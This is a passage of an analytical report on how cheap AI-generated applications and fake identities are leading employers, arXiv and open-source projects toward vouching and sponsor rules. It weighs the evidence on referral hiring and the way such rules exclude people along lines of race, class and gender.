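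Ratings also tend to rise until they carry little information. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that the median seller on eBay had 100% positive feedback. Many dissatisfied buyers leave no review, so they got a better measure by dividing a seller's positive reviews by all the seller's transactions, which meant a missing review counted against the seller. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden found that public ratings in a large online labour market climbed for years, while employers' private feedback did not. They concluded that employers dislike harming workers, and that a mediocre review does more harm as average ratings rise.

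Freelancer.com's score may be less affected by this, because it counts the number of reviews as well as how good they are. Two hundred five-star reviews still count for more than two. But this puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have few reviews even if their work is excellent.

Other sellers buy their reviews. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through Facebook groups and refunded them for the product. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews. After they stopped, many of the products received one-star reviews from ordinary customers. Language models can now write fake reviews for almost nothing, but on sites that require reviewers to buy the product first, the seller still has to pay for that purchase.

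Requiring a booking before a review seems to help prevent fakes. Dina Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, where only people who had booked a room could. Independent hotels, which gain more from fake reviews than chains do, had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia.

On Freelancer.com, employers and freelancers rate each other after finishing a job that the employer has paid for through the site. A fraudster with a second account could still post twenty $30 jobs and hire himself for all of them. If the site kept a tenth of each payment, twenty five-star reviews would cost him $60. To catch him, the site would have to notice that the two accounts shared a device or a bank card, or check that a different real person stood behind each. A reputation system therefore needs a way to tell whether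 accounts belong to different people, and the need grows as employers rely more on its ratings.

### Where hires come from

Most employers have no equivalent of Freelancer.com's reviews, since no public record shows how well an accountant did in her last three jobs. If easily faked applications were pushing employers back to personal networks, the share of new staff hired through referrals should be rising. The available figures come from companies that sell recruiting software and track hiring in their customers' systems. Those customers are probably not typical employers, and several of the companies sell products that they say will fix the problem they describe.

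Axios reports figures from Ashby, a recruiting software company, showing about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. *Are referred candidates more likely to get hired?* (Westmark, 2025), Ashby's analysis of 38 million applications from 2021 to 2024, found that referrals fell from 2% of applications to less than 1%. Over the same years, inbound applicants' chances of an offer fell from 7 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

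Career advisers often point out that referred candidates have better chances than everyone else. Niderost (2025), in *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report*, gives figures from Gem, another recruiting-software company, covering 165 million applications between June 2021 and May 2025. Referred candidates were 11 times as likely as inbound applicants to be hired. A flood of applications raises this ratio even if employers don't change how they choose, so the ratio alone is not strong evidence for the importance of connections.

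Suppose a company hires 5 of its 100 inbound applicants and 1 of its 5 referred candidates. Then applying becomes easier, and 300 people apply for the same jobs.

| | Before the flood | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound applications | 100 | 300 |
| Inbound hires | 5 | 5 |
| Chance for an inbound applicant | 5% | 1.7% |
| Referrals | 5 | 5 |
| Referral hires | 1 | 1 |
| Chance for a referred candidate | 20% | 20% |
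| Referred candidate's advantage | 4 times | 12 times |
| Referrals' share of hires | 17% | 17% |

The advantage of a referral can triple even if a company hires the same number of people through friends as before. Ashby's figures roughly fit this pattern. Inbound volume tripled, which by itself would have cut an inbound applicant's chances from 7 in 1,000 to 2.3 in 1,000, and Westmark reports 2 in 1,000. Job seekers are still right to look for a referral, because their odds have changed, but the ratio doesn't show that employers trust referrals more than they used to.

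The share of hires is a better measure, and it shows no sign of a return to personal networks. Maurer (2016) reported figures from a third company, Lever, in which referrals made up 16% of hires and inbound applicants about half. One in 16 referred candidates got the job, compared with one in 152 inbound applicants, so referred candidates were already 9.5 times as likely to be hired in 2016, years before ChatGPT. In Gem's later figures, job boards and companies' own marketing also accounted for about half of hires, from roughly 90% of applications.

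Westmark's *The State of Startup Hiring* (2026) gives the most recent figures, mostly from 2025, for more than 1,200 young, venture-backed companies. Referrals supplied 15% of their hires and inbound applications 42%, compared with 18% and 53% at Ashby's customers of all sizes. According to Westmark, an earlier Ashby analysis found fewer hires coming from referrals over time and more from inbound applications. He expected more referrals at startups, since founders are supposed to hire people they know. But the share was lowest, at 12%, in the smallest companies, which have fewer employees to make referrals, and reached 19% in the largest.

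Small startups instead relied heavily on sourcing, in which a recruiter picks out people and writes to them. Sourcing supplied 30% of hires at companies with fewer than 25 employees. A fake candidate has to wait for a recruiter to write, though a convincing profile on a networking site may attract one.

Recruiters increasingly approach people already in their company's files. According to Niderost, 46% of sourced hires in Gem's data came from a company's own database of past applicants and contacts, up from 26% in 2021. Some had reached the final round for an earlier job. Old files are hard to fake afterwards. Using them also resembles relying on past dealings, which Granovetter considered the best source of information, though those dealings may amount to two interviews.

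These figures could miss some return to vouching. A manager who hires a friend without advertising the job may never enter a referral in the software. An employee may also tell a friend to apply through the website, which the system may record as an inbound application. Ashby's published trend ends in 2024, and its startup figures cover little more than a year. Averages over all jobs could also hide a change in the remote technical jobs that impostors want most. But if fakes had already driven employers back to personal contacts on a large scale, the share of referrals should have begun to rise by 2025, and in Ashby's data it had not.

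### More interviews, and more of them in person

Employers have responded more visibly by interviewing candidates more. Gem's customers held 33% more interviews per hire than in 2021. The rise may have other causes, since companies cut hiring sharply after 2021 and could be more selective.

Greenhouse, which also sells recruiting software, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that 57% said they had added another human interview in response to the surge in applications. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 90% of the 500 British and Irish respondents had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications,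 and that 49% of those had added a human interview, which is about 44% of all 500. If Greenhouse calculated the 57% in the same way, as a share of only those who had changed their process, then fewer than 57% of all respondents in the five countries had added an interview.

In a November 2025 Greenhouse survey of 665 American recruiters and hiring managers, 39% of the hiring managers said they were holding more in-person interviews to check that candidates were authentic, according to HR Dive. The consulting firm Korn Ferry has also described recruiters returning to in-person interviews, which it called a "decidedly retro approach".

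Unlike vouching, meeting a candidate in person requires no mutual acquaintance. The candidate only has to get to the meeting. There, the employer can check whether the person on the video call exists and whether he can answer questions without help from software. Meeting in person does little against lent identities and stand-ins.

In-person interviews also come too late to help a company screen a large number of applications. The startups in Ashby's data interviewed about 15 people for every hire, out of some 300 to 350 applicants. Suppose a company receives 330 applications, 33 of them fake, and can't tell which ones are fake by reading them. One or two of the 15 people it interviews will probably be fake. Inviting the last three candidates to its office is affordable because the company pays for only three trips, and any fake among them must either appear or drop out. But a person or a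 program still has to choose the 15 people to interview from the 330 applications.

Employers increasingly use software to make that first choice. Human Resources Director reports that 52% of respondents to Greenhouse's 2026 survey already used AI interviews, in which software asks the questions, and that 73% used them or planned to within a year. Daniel Chait, Greenhouse's chief executive, argues that only three applications in 100 lead to an interview and that employers can't close that gap by adding human interviews. He has a commercial interest in this argument, since Greenhouse recommends interviewing every applicant by AI, but the arithmetic supports him on the size of the problem. A 15-minute conversation with each of 330 applicants would take more than 80 hours, whereas startups in Ashby's data spend 21 to 29 hours of interviewers' time on a technical hire.

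An AI interview restores some of the effort that applying used to take, since a real applicant must spend 15 minutes on it. A fraudster will spend less effort if software can answer the questions in a synthetic voice. A human interviewer may notice the fake voice quickly, but an AI interviewer would need its own way to detect it. Greenhouse's chief executive has described an "AI doom loop", in which job seekers use AI to send more applications and employers use AI to reject them. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 49% of American job seekers said they were sending more applications than a year earlier.

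Other employers look for technical clues. Ashby offers a tool that uses applicants' device, internet address and email history to flag possible fraud. These clues don't show whether an applicant can do the work, but a language model can't improve them as it can a letter.

In the 2026 survey, 90% of employers believed they had turned away genuine candidates because an application looked fake or machine-written, and 34% said they often did so. Nobody checked those rejections, so the figures don't show how many were mistakes.

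## Preprint servers and software projects that now ask newcomers for a sponsor

Employers on Freelancer.com turned to ratings when cover letters became much less informative. arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, has no such ratings, and in January 2026 it began asking many more newcomers for a sponsor. Ghostty, Hashimoto's software project, now asks outside programmers for one too. These are the clearest cases of a return to vouching, but both projects were mainly responding to a flood of low-grade work made with AI. Fake people were only part of that problem, since real people can also submit worthless work under their own names.

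arXiv began as a way around personal networks. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls that in the 1980s the major institutes mailed their new papers only to friends, because postage cost money. As a graduate student, he sat in a hallway waiting for a professor to finish with the papers and throw them out. In 1991 the physicist Paul Ginsparg wrote programs that distributed papers automatically. The early users were professional researchers, and Sigurðsson says the system ran on reputation, since colleagues would notice if someone kept posting bad work. arXiv still trusts established authors, whose next paper usually goes through unless something looks wrong. Strangers have no reputation in the field to lose, so moderators look at their papers more closely.

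### arXiv's endorsement rule

Language models have made it much easier for outsiders to write something that resembles a scientific paper. Data & Society, a research institute, describes a hike on which Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. The chatbot laid out a strategy, starting with an abstract in the style of a journal. Ginsparg had been worrying about a rise in arXiv's rejections since 2023, the year language models came into wide use.

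arXiv has long required an endorsement before someone posts a first paper in a field, but it used to give one automatically to most people with an email address at a known university or research institute. Since 21 January 2026, the address alone has not been enough. A first-time author needs either an earlier paper in the field or an endorsement from an established arXiv author. *Math Endorsement*, the server's help page for mathematicians, asks for both an institutional address and a paper that the newcomer wrote with somebody who has already posted it. Anyone who lacks either has to fix that or find an endorser.

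An arXiv endorser must have posted several papers in the same field within the past five years. arXiv asks endorsers either to know the newcomer or to see the paper. They don't have to check that the work is correct, but they should make sure it belongs in the field and refuse anyone who doesn't know the field's basic facts. arXiv can later revoke an author's endorsement or stop someone from endorsing others.

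The obvious endorser for a doctoral student is their thesis adviser. A newcomer with no such contact can look up papers that their work cites, follow a link that shows which authors may endorse, and write to one of them. So the rule does not strictly require a personal connection, although arXiv recommends asking someone the newcomer knows.

According to the help page, the purpose is to verify that contributors "belong to the scientific community". An email address is weak evidence of that, because universities give accounts to many people who do no research. The address also may not show who is using the account.

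### Fake reviewers with real university addresses

*Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers got around an email check to review their own papers. Large AI conferences accept only about 15% to 25% of submissions, so a favourable review is valuable. These conferences also need thousands of reviewers within days, and many of them recruit through online forms.

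A dishonest researcher signed up as a reviewer under another real researcher's name, giving that person's employer and publications but an email address that the fraudster controlled. The conference organisers judged the publications good enough and accepted the reviewer. The fraudster then asked to review suitable papers, including their own, or adjusted the false profile so that the matching software would assign those papers to it. Some fraudsters ran several profiles to improve their chances.

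Investigators at OpenReview, a non-profit platform that handles reviewing for most of the leading AI conferences, found 94 such profiles in 2024 and 2025. All 94 had passed the platform's email check, in which the owner of an address clicks on a link. This shows that someone controls the address but doesn't establish who they are. Of the addresses, 92 belonged to reputable universities and two to defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so a fraudster with access to one account could create an address resembling someone else's name.

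This was impersonation and didn't depend on AI, and the count covers only the profiles that OpenReview caught. But the case shows why an institution might stop relying on university addresses, as arXiv did a few months later.

Shah and colleagues recommend checking that reviewers use the same email address or account as on their earlier papers. For people who have not published on the platform, they suggest vouching, provided that misconduct also has consequences for people connected to the cheat. They cite arXiv's endorsements as an example. They also warn that universities often let applicants supply their recommenders' contact details, so an applicant could give an address they control and write the recommendation themselves. arXiv's method is safer in this respect because an endorser must already have an account and several papers on the server, so a newcomer can't simply invent one.

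However, an endorsement covers only the person who submits the paper. CERN Courier (2026) quotes Sigurðsson as saying that some submitters have added a whole scientific collaboration to a paper without telling it, despite having no connection to it. Nobody asks an endorser to confirm the other names on a paper, and a false co-author can make an unknown submitter look well connected.

### What endorsers do with requests

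One astronomer refuses every endorsement request because there are too many to sort through in the time available. This does newcomers little harm if other endorsers say yes, but the server depends on enough people being willing to endorse.

Martin Monperrus, who says generative AI has brought him more endorsement requests, endorses strangers after three checks. The author must have a LinkedIn profile with the site's identity verification badge, because without it, he says, he couldn't tell a researcher from a fake account or a bot. The author must also send the complete paper, which Monperrus skims to see whether it is a genuine contribution and then runs through an automated AI review.

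An endorsement from Monperrus therefore rests largely on a company's identity check and a program's assessment of the paper. arXiv could run both checks itself for every newcomer. Unlike someone vouching for a former colleague, Monperrus doesn't need to know the author. He adds a quick expert look and puts his name to the decision, though only arXiv's administrators see his name.

Other newcomers look for endorsers among people they already know, as the rule intends. In February, Osterbye (2026) forwarded arXiv's endorsement request to the mailing list of Pharo, a programming language, with a first paper attached. The paper was for arXiv's section on computation and language, so only someone who had published enough in that field could help. A programmer may have many colleagues who can vouch for them but know nobody whom arXiv accepts as an endorser.

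An independent researcher who sought an exemption from arXiv's endorsement rule published the correspondence as *Open Letter* (2026). The researcher had told arXiv of a disability and proposed that it hold papers provisionally while its staff reviewed them. According to the letter, arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions and kept no list of endorsers beyond what its site shows. *Open Letter* argues that the rule looks neutral but disproportionately harms disabled people, in breach of American disability law. This is one person's claim about one case, and it relies on the federal funding of Cornell University, which ran arXiv until July 2026.

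The exchange took place between 11 and 16 January 2026, before the new rule. Independent researchers already needed an endorser then, and the rule has extended the requirement to newcomers at universities. These newcomers will usually find an endorser more easily than independent researchers do, since many have a colleague nearby who can endorse them.

### More papers than before

arXiv's sponsor rule has not stopped the surge in submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. The previous doubling, from 9,869, took eight years.

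Endorsement affects only newcomers, but Boboris describes a sharp rise in papers per author. Suppose a server receives 20,000 papers a month, 2,000 of them from first-time authors. An endorsement rule that turns away half the newcomers' papers removes 1,000. If AI helps the other authors write a third more, they add 6,000, and the server ends up with 25,000.

arXiv therefore introduced a limit on 1 October 2026 on how fast anyone can submit, whatever their reputation. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The limit had not reduced the total by the end of its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions for October. The endorsement rule may help to enforce the limit, because a second account under a false name would need its own endorser.

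arXiv's moderators can also suspend authors for a year if a paper contains clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. After the suspension, some authors must get their work through peer review at a reputable journal or conference before arXiv will accept it, typically for three papers. For these authors, arXiv relies on other institutions' formal checks instead of trusting them itself.

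engrXiv, a smaller server for engineering papers, has avoided sponsors. Its submissions rose from about 60 a month to nearly 200, often from self-described independent researchers who "may or may not be real people". It decided to examine suspicious papers more closely and ask some independent researchers to verify their identity, because it believes that good engineering research also happens outside universities. Unlike an endorser who reads the paper, an identity check can't turn away a real person with a machine-written one.

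### How Vouch works

Software maintainers have the same difficulty with proposed changes, which programmers call pull requests. Hashimoto's tool, Vouch, keeps a list of approved and blocked contributors alongside a project's code. *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, published by It's FOSS, explains that the tool can automatically close a pull request from anyone who isn't approved. Maintainers approve or denounce people by writing a comment.

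Only maintainers, the people with permission to change the project's code, can vouch for newcomers. The people they approve can't approve others, so one accomplice can't bring in a chain of fake identities, as could happen in a web of trust. But maintainers have to do all the vouching, and they started using the tool because they were short of time.

To get approved in Hashimoto's projects, newcomers only have to introduce themselves and describe what they would like to contribute. A language model can write such an introduction, so a maintainer learns little from reading it. Whoever planted the xz backdoor would have been approved too. This kind of approval is much weaker than a vouch from someone who has worked with the newcomer. The requirement mostly deters people who would send a machine-written change to a project they had never looked at and wouldn't bother to write an introduction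 first. A maintainer still has to review and accept an approved contributor's code before it enters the program.

Denouncing is meant to deal with contributors who get in and misbehave, but it would have missed most of the recent slop pull requests. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop" or something similar, and found 1,786 from 1,074 accounts up to July 2026. Even if every project had shared one list and denounced each account at its first offence, the first pull request from each account would still have arrived, so denouncing could have prevented at most 712 of them, or 40%. Senders could also have opened new accounts. Refusing everyone by default is therefore a more important part of Vouch than denouncing.

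Projects can combine their lists of approved contributors, so that someone approved by one project doesn't have to start again at another. This saves honest people time, but it also spreads mistakes. If 20 projects accept one another's approvals and each has an independent 1% chance of approving a particular bad contributor, there is an 18% chance that at least one will, which lets that person into all 20.

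### Bans, disclosure and closed projects

Ghostty and Vouch itself use the vouching system. Other projects facing the same flood of AI-generated submissions have responded in several ways, some of which don't depend on who the contributor is. cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports overwhelmed its maintainers. Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source code, banned contributions generated by language models.

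Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, examined the rules that 67 prominent projects and organisations had published by February 2026. They sorted these into three approaches:

- Some reject AI-generated contributions outright, often because nobody can be sure where the code came from or who owns it.
- Others allow AI within limits, for instance by requiring contributors to disclose it and take responsibility for the result.
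- The rest apply their ordinary standards of quality to everything, without special rules for AI.

Yang and colleagues found explicit rules on AI contributions in only 37 of the 800 most popular repositories on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Such rules were therefore still rare in the month that Hashimoto released Vouch, and the study came too early to show how many projects would adopt it. Yang and colleagues reached the other 30 cases by following links from those 37, and they did not try to estimate how common each response is.

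Disclosure rules also depend on people's honesty. Raskin and colleagues found that senders had disclosed using AI in only 14% of the flagged pull requests. The overall disclosure rate is probably higher, since maintainers may be less likely to label a change as slop when its author has disclosed using AI.

GitHub has since made it easier to keep strangers out. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) reports that in February 2026 GitHub let projects turn off pull requests or restrict them to existing collaborators. It later added limits on pull requests from people who lack permission to change the code, with exemptions for those a project trusts. GitHub gave the rise in AI-assisted pull requests as one reason. The exemptions work rather like Vouch's list, but a project can use them without asking newcomers to find a sponsor.

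Robles and German studied AI policies at 209 projects and found several that restrict outside code. They describe five whose maintainers use AI heavily themselves.

| Project | Who may submit code | What others can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | People it invites | Reports, analysis and background on problems |
| Ladybird, a web browser | Its own maintainers | Reports, testing and technical discussion |
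| Swamp | Its own development team | Reports of problems and requests |
| Symfony Language Tools | Its own maintainers | Reports of problems |
| Ghostty | People a maintainer has vouched for | Reports, discussion and requests for a vouch |

Of the five projects, only Ghostty uses vouching, though Codex's invitations come close. Some maintainers prefer to refuse outside code altogether. The five are only examples, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all projects vouch.

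Robles and German explain this by the time reviewing takes. Suppose a maintainer needs 30 minutes to review any proposed change, and one in five from strangers is worth accepting. Each accepted change then takes 150 minutes of review. If vouching raises the share to four in five, that falls to about 38 minutes. But vouching only reduces the number of bad changes and doesn't make a good one quicker to review, so if the maintainer can direct an AI agent to write the same change and check the result in 20 minutes, it still makes sense to refuse outside code and ask people only to report problems.

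On this account, AI fills maintainers' inboxes but may also weaken the case for vouching in software, because it gives projects less reason to admit newcomers at all, whether or not they are real people.

Vouching also can't settle disputes about what trusted people do. A member of the technical committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running programs, submitted 19,000 lines of code that he had generated with Claude Code. Nobody doubted his identity, but more than 80 developers petitioned for a ban on AI-assisted contributions.

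### Effects on newcomers and on quality

Robles and German consider it too early to know the long-term effects of restricting outside code. They worry mainly about the supply of future maintainers, whom projects find among people who began by sending in small fixes. If maintainers choose who may contribute, they could favor people like themselves and end up with similar successors. Users would also lose the chance to write a feature that the maintainers don't consider a priority and persuade them to accept it. Ghostty may avoid some of this because newcomers can get in by introducing themselves, but a project that required an acquaintance's recommendation would not.

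Newcomers were already doing worse before any of these projects asked them for a sponsor. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects, which found that in 2025 pull requests rose, maintainers accepted a smaller share of them, and one-time contributors lost ground relative to others. A fair test would therefore compare newcomers' chances under vouching with their chances in an open but overwhelmed project, where a good first contribution may go unread.

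The evidence on quality is similarly thin. Raskin and colleagues counted and classified bad pull requests but did not test remedies. Their monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed above 320 in June and July. Two projects account for 42% of the total, and only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any labelled bad pull requests, so most maintainers either don't have the problem or don't label it. The levelling off after May could reflect new restrictions or maintainers getting tired of labelling.

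arXiv's rejection rates were still climbing in July 2026, six months after the endorsement rule took effect, though they might have climbed faster without it. The totals include both newcomers and established authors, so they can't show whether first-time authors with an endorser write better papers than those who used to qualify with a university address. arXiv could find out by comparing the rejection rates of first-time authors before and after 21 January, but it would also need to know how many good newcomers never found an endorser.

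## Who is shut out by each way of checking

Newcomers who never find an endorser don't appear in arXiv's records, so its staff can't easily tell how many there are or what they have in common. Research on friendship and hiring suggests they are likely to differ from existing members. People mostly know others like themselves, a tendency sociologists call homophily, so a rule that admits newcomers on the word of existing members favours newcomers who resemble those members.

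The invented organisation that required a vouch admitted 1,800 of its 9,000 real applicants. Suppose those applicants belong to two equally qualified groups of 4,500, and that 30% of group A but only 10% of group B can find someone to vouch for them. The organisation then admits 1,350 people from group A and 450 from group B. Managers who looked only at the totals, 1,800 real people and 2 fakes admitted, would not see this difference.

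### Friendship across race and class

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of decades of research, concludes that race and ethnicity divide Americans' personal networks most sharply, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. A national survey from the 1980s asked adults who they discussed important matters with. Only 8% of those who named at least two people included anyone of another race. This is partly because people named relatives, but even those who named no relatives had only a quarter of the racial diversity that random choice would have produced.

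Some homophily simply reflects the makeup of the group. If nine in ten employees of a company are white, most of anyone's colleagues there will be white, whatever they prefer. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, and they separate it from the extra similarity that arises because people live, study and spend their free time among people like themselves, or choose to associate with them. Homophily also tends to be stronger between people who have several kinds of relationship, such as colleagues who are also neighbours and friends. Requiring the voucher to know the newcomer well makes it harder for fakes to get in, but it also narrows the range of real people who can.

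Law professor Chika Okafor argues that minorities can lose out through networks simply because their group is smaller (Northwestern University, 2025). If so, an employer who ignores race could still disadvantage some applicants by relying on referrals.

Class divides friendships too. In *Social capital I*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) ranked 72.2 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44 by social and economic status, using clues such as education and the average income of the neighbourhood. People in the lower half drew 38.8% of their friends from the upper half, while people in the upper half drew 70.6% of theirs from it. Only 2.5% of the bottom tenth's friends came from the top tenth. The divide was about as strong among each person's ten closest friends.

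Suppose an office accepts vouches only from doctors, lawyers and others in the top tenth. An applicant in the bottom tenth with 200 Facebook friends would have about 5 people to ask, compared with 20 if class had no effect on friendship. Some of the 5 may be old classmates who would hesitate to sign a legal declaration. The British list of people approved to vouch partly avoids this problem by including pub landlords and Post Office officials.

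Bringing rich and poor people into the same places would help only up to a point. *Social capital II* (Chetty, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) attributes about half of the social divide between them to their belonging to different schools, churches and other groups. The rest arises because people tend to befriend their own class even within a group. A scholarship student may share a lecture hall with many future solicitors and still not know any of them well enough to ask them to vouch.

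### How referrals pass an advantage on

Unequal access to vouches can also reinforce itself, because the people admitted today will vouch for tomorrow's newcomers. *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020) models this process with two groups, blue and green, whose members are equally able on average. Each firm has one worker about to retire, who refers somebody from the next generation, usually from the same group. The firm learns how able that person is and decides whether to make an offer. If it doesn't hire them, it can hire one worker at random from a pool of everyone who had no referral or has already been turned down.

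Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 firms, 1,000 blue job seekers and 1,000 green ones, and half of each group are good workers. Blue workers hold 700 of the current jobs. Everyone refers a random member of their own group, so some job seekers get several referrals and others none. Firms hire the good people referred to them and fill the remaining jobs from the pool.

| | Blue | Green |
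|---|---|---|
| Workers making referrals | 700 | 300 |
| Job seekers with at least one referral | 503 | 259 |
| Job seekers with two or more | 156 | 37 |
| Hired through a referral | 252 | 130 |
| Hired from the open pool | 286 | 332 |
| Total hired | 538 | 462 |

Green job seekers are just as able as the others but get 46% of the jobs. That is far more than the 30% their elders held, because most firms end up hiring from the open pool. If firms hired only through referrals, green job seekers would get 130 of 382 jobs, or 34%. A vouching rule therefore does much less harm where newcomers have another way to get in.

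Pay would remain more unequal than employment. In the model, workers earn more than the minimum only if two firms compete for them. That requires at least two referrals, and four times as many blue job seekers as green ones have two or more. Firms also lose, because many blue job seekers are referred more than once, so 1,000 referrals reach only 762 different people. If each group held half the jobs, the same number of referrals would reach about 787.

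People without a referral are also hurt by the quality of the other workers in the pool. Half of all job seekers are good workers, but only 38% of those in the pool are, because firms have hired good workers out of it and sent bad ones back. Bolte and colleagues call this the lemons effect. Someone without a referral is as likely as ever to be good, but firms expect less of them because they can't tell who has already been turned down.

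Synthetic identities have a similar effect. Once the invented organisation has admitted its 1,800 vouched applicants and 2 fakes, the share of fakes among everyone left rises from 10% to about 12%. Real people without a vouch then look slightly more suspicious, though nothing about them has changed.

Another danger is that the results seem to justify the system. In the example, 64% of the blue workers hired are good, compared with 59% of the green ones, because more of the blue workers came through a referral that tested them. A manager who judged the two groups by the current staff would conclude that blue applicants were better.

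Bolte and colleagues propose, as one remedy, that recruitment platforms show which people in the pool have never had a referral. Firms would then choose from them first. In the example, half of the hires from the pool would be good instead of 38%, and each group would get 500 jobs. The even split comes from the numbers chosen here, but in the model, showing this information always increases both green employment and total production if firms were already hiring from the pool.

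Inequality in the model fades over generations if both groups favour their own in ways that balance out, though this may take a very long time. It can become permanent if workers must pay for training before they know whether anyone will refer them. Green workers can expect to gain less from training, so fewer of them pay for it and fewer get jobs, leaving the next generation with fewer people to refer them. A small, one-off increase in green employment usually raises green employment in every later generation.

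### Men who could have referred women

Innovations for Poverty Action, a research charity, wanted more women to conduct its household surveys in Malawi, where usually only 15% to 20% of the interviewers it hired were women. In 2011 it advertised with posters, tested each applicant, and then offered them a fee to refer a friend or relative. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2016), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, randomly assigned applicants to refer a man, a woman, or someone of either sex.

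In a recruitment study in Malawi, women made up 38% of the people who answered posters, but only 30% of the people referred by applicants who could choose a man or a woman. Given that choice, men referred other men 77% of the time, and women referred other women 43% of the time. When men had to refer a woman, 84% made a referral, the same share as when they had to refer a man, and the women they referred were as likely to qualify as the men. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Job Networks on Women's Recruitment in Malawi*, the men were as well connected to qualified women as to qualified men.

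Men who were paid more if the person they referred qualified still referred women only about a fifth of the time. Women's referrals did not make up for this, since the people they referred were somewhat less likely to qualify.

If the people referred had gone on to make referrals in the same proportions, the share of women would have fallen from 38% to 31%, then 29%. It would have stayed there because men favoured men much more than women favoured women. An employer that relied on such referrals could keep hiring too few women indefinitely without rejecting any because of their sex.

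The applicants were not yet employees, and some may have avoided recommending strong rivals for the same jobs. Even so, the experiment suggests a simple remedy. An employer can ask staff to name a qualified woman, or one man and one woman, instead of whoever comes to mind.

### Equal use of contacts, unequal results

Vouching can favour one group over another even when both use personal contacts equally often. For *Race and Networks in the Job Search Process*, Pedulla and Pager (2019) surveyed American job seekers up to nine times over 18 months and analysed 13,643 applications from 1,082 white and 307 Black people. White applicants heard about the job from friends, relatives or former colleagues in 23% of their applications, and Black applicants in 25%. But when the researchers compared each person's applications with one another, a personal contact raised the chance of an offer by about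 6 percentage points for white job seekers and about 3 for Black job seekers.

Black job seekers' contacts were less useful partly because they were less likely to work at the company hiring. Among applications that began with a contact, white applicants knew somebody at the company 65% of the time and Black applicants 56%. Contacts also got in touch with the employer for 25% of white applicants and 20% of Black ones, and this difference remained when the applicant knew someone at the company. These differences, and a smaller one in introductions to company staff, explain just under a fifth of the racial gap in job offers. Employers' treatment of the applicants may account for much of the rest, but the survey could not observe it.

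Earlier research that Pedulla and Pager cite suggests why contacts hold back. Sandra Smith found that people in poorer Black communities were often insecure in their own jobs and unwilling to risk them by recommending someone who might do badly. Rules that punish careless vouching would give them another reason to refuse. Deirdre Royster found, in a study of Black and white graduates of a vocational school, that the same teachers did more to help the white students find work. Accepting formal referees such as social workers gives more people somebody to ask, but a referee may try harder for some clients than for others.

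Minorities would not necessarily be better off without referrals. A rough calculation from the survey's averages puts the chance of an offer for Black applicants at 8% with a contact and 5% without one, compared with 13% and 7% for white applicants. Black applicants did worse either way, but a contact raised their chances by more than half, and they would lose that advantage if employers stopped accepting referrals.

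### Workplaces where referrals did little harm

Homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, makes referrals favor whichever group already holds the jobs. The same referral policy can therefore shut people out of one company and bring them into another. *Networks, Race, and Hiring* (Fernandez and Fernandez-Mateo, 2006) traces the chain of contacts that led to one employer with desirable jobs to find where minority candidates dropped out. They could drop out because the employer had no minority staff to make referrals, because its minority staff didn't pass on news of vacancies, or because the people they referred failed at a later stage of screening. Employee referrals supplied 30.2% of the applications with a known source. Personal networks affected several stages of hiring, but there was little evidence that they cut minorities off from jobs at this employer.

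In their study of Malawi, Beaman and colleagues mention a call centre where men, rather than women, were less likely to get referrals. This may be because call centres employ many women.

The effect can also be modest and temporary. In *The Dynamics of Referral Hiring and Racial Inequality*, Miller and Schmutte found that young Brazilian firms were more likely to hire people of the founder's race and less likely to dismiss them. The difference shrank as firms hired more people, presumably because later employees had wider circles of acquaintances. Miller and Schmutte estimate that nonwhite people's share of hires at the average new firm is 4% below the level at which it would eventually settle, though few firms grow large enough to reach that level.

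Employers can also influence who makes referrals. In *Missing Links* (2013), Brian Rubineau and Roberto Fernandez simulated referral hiring and concluded that policies aimed at the people who refer could remove most of its segregating effect. Suppose a company has 80 men and 20 women, each employee refers one person, and four out of five referrals are of the referrer's own sex. The men refer 16 women and the women refer 16, so 32 of the 100 people referred are women. If the company persuaded each woman to refer two people, 48 of the 120 people referred would be women, or 40%. An institution that uses vouching could likewise invite members of under-represented groups to vouch first, or let them vouch for more people.

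### People without documents

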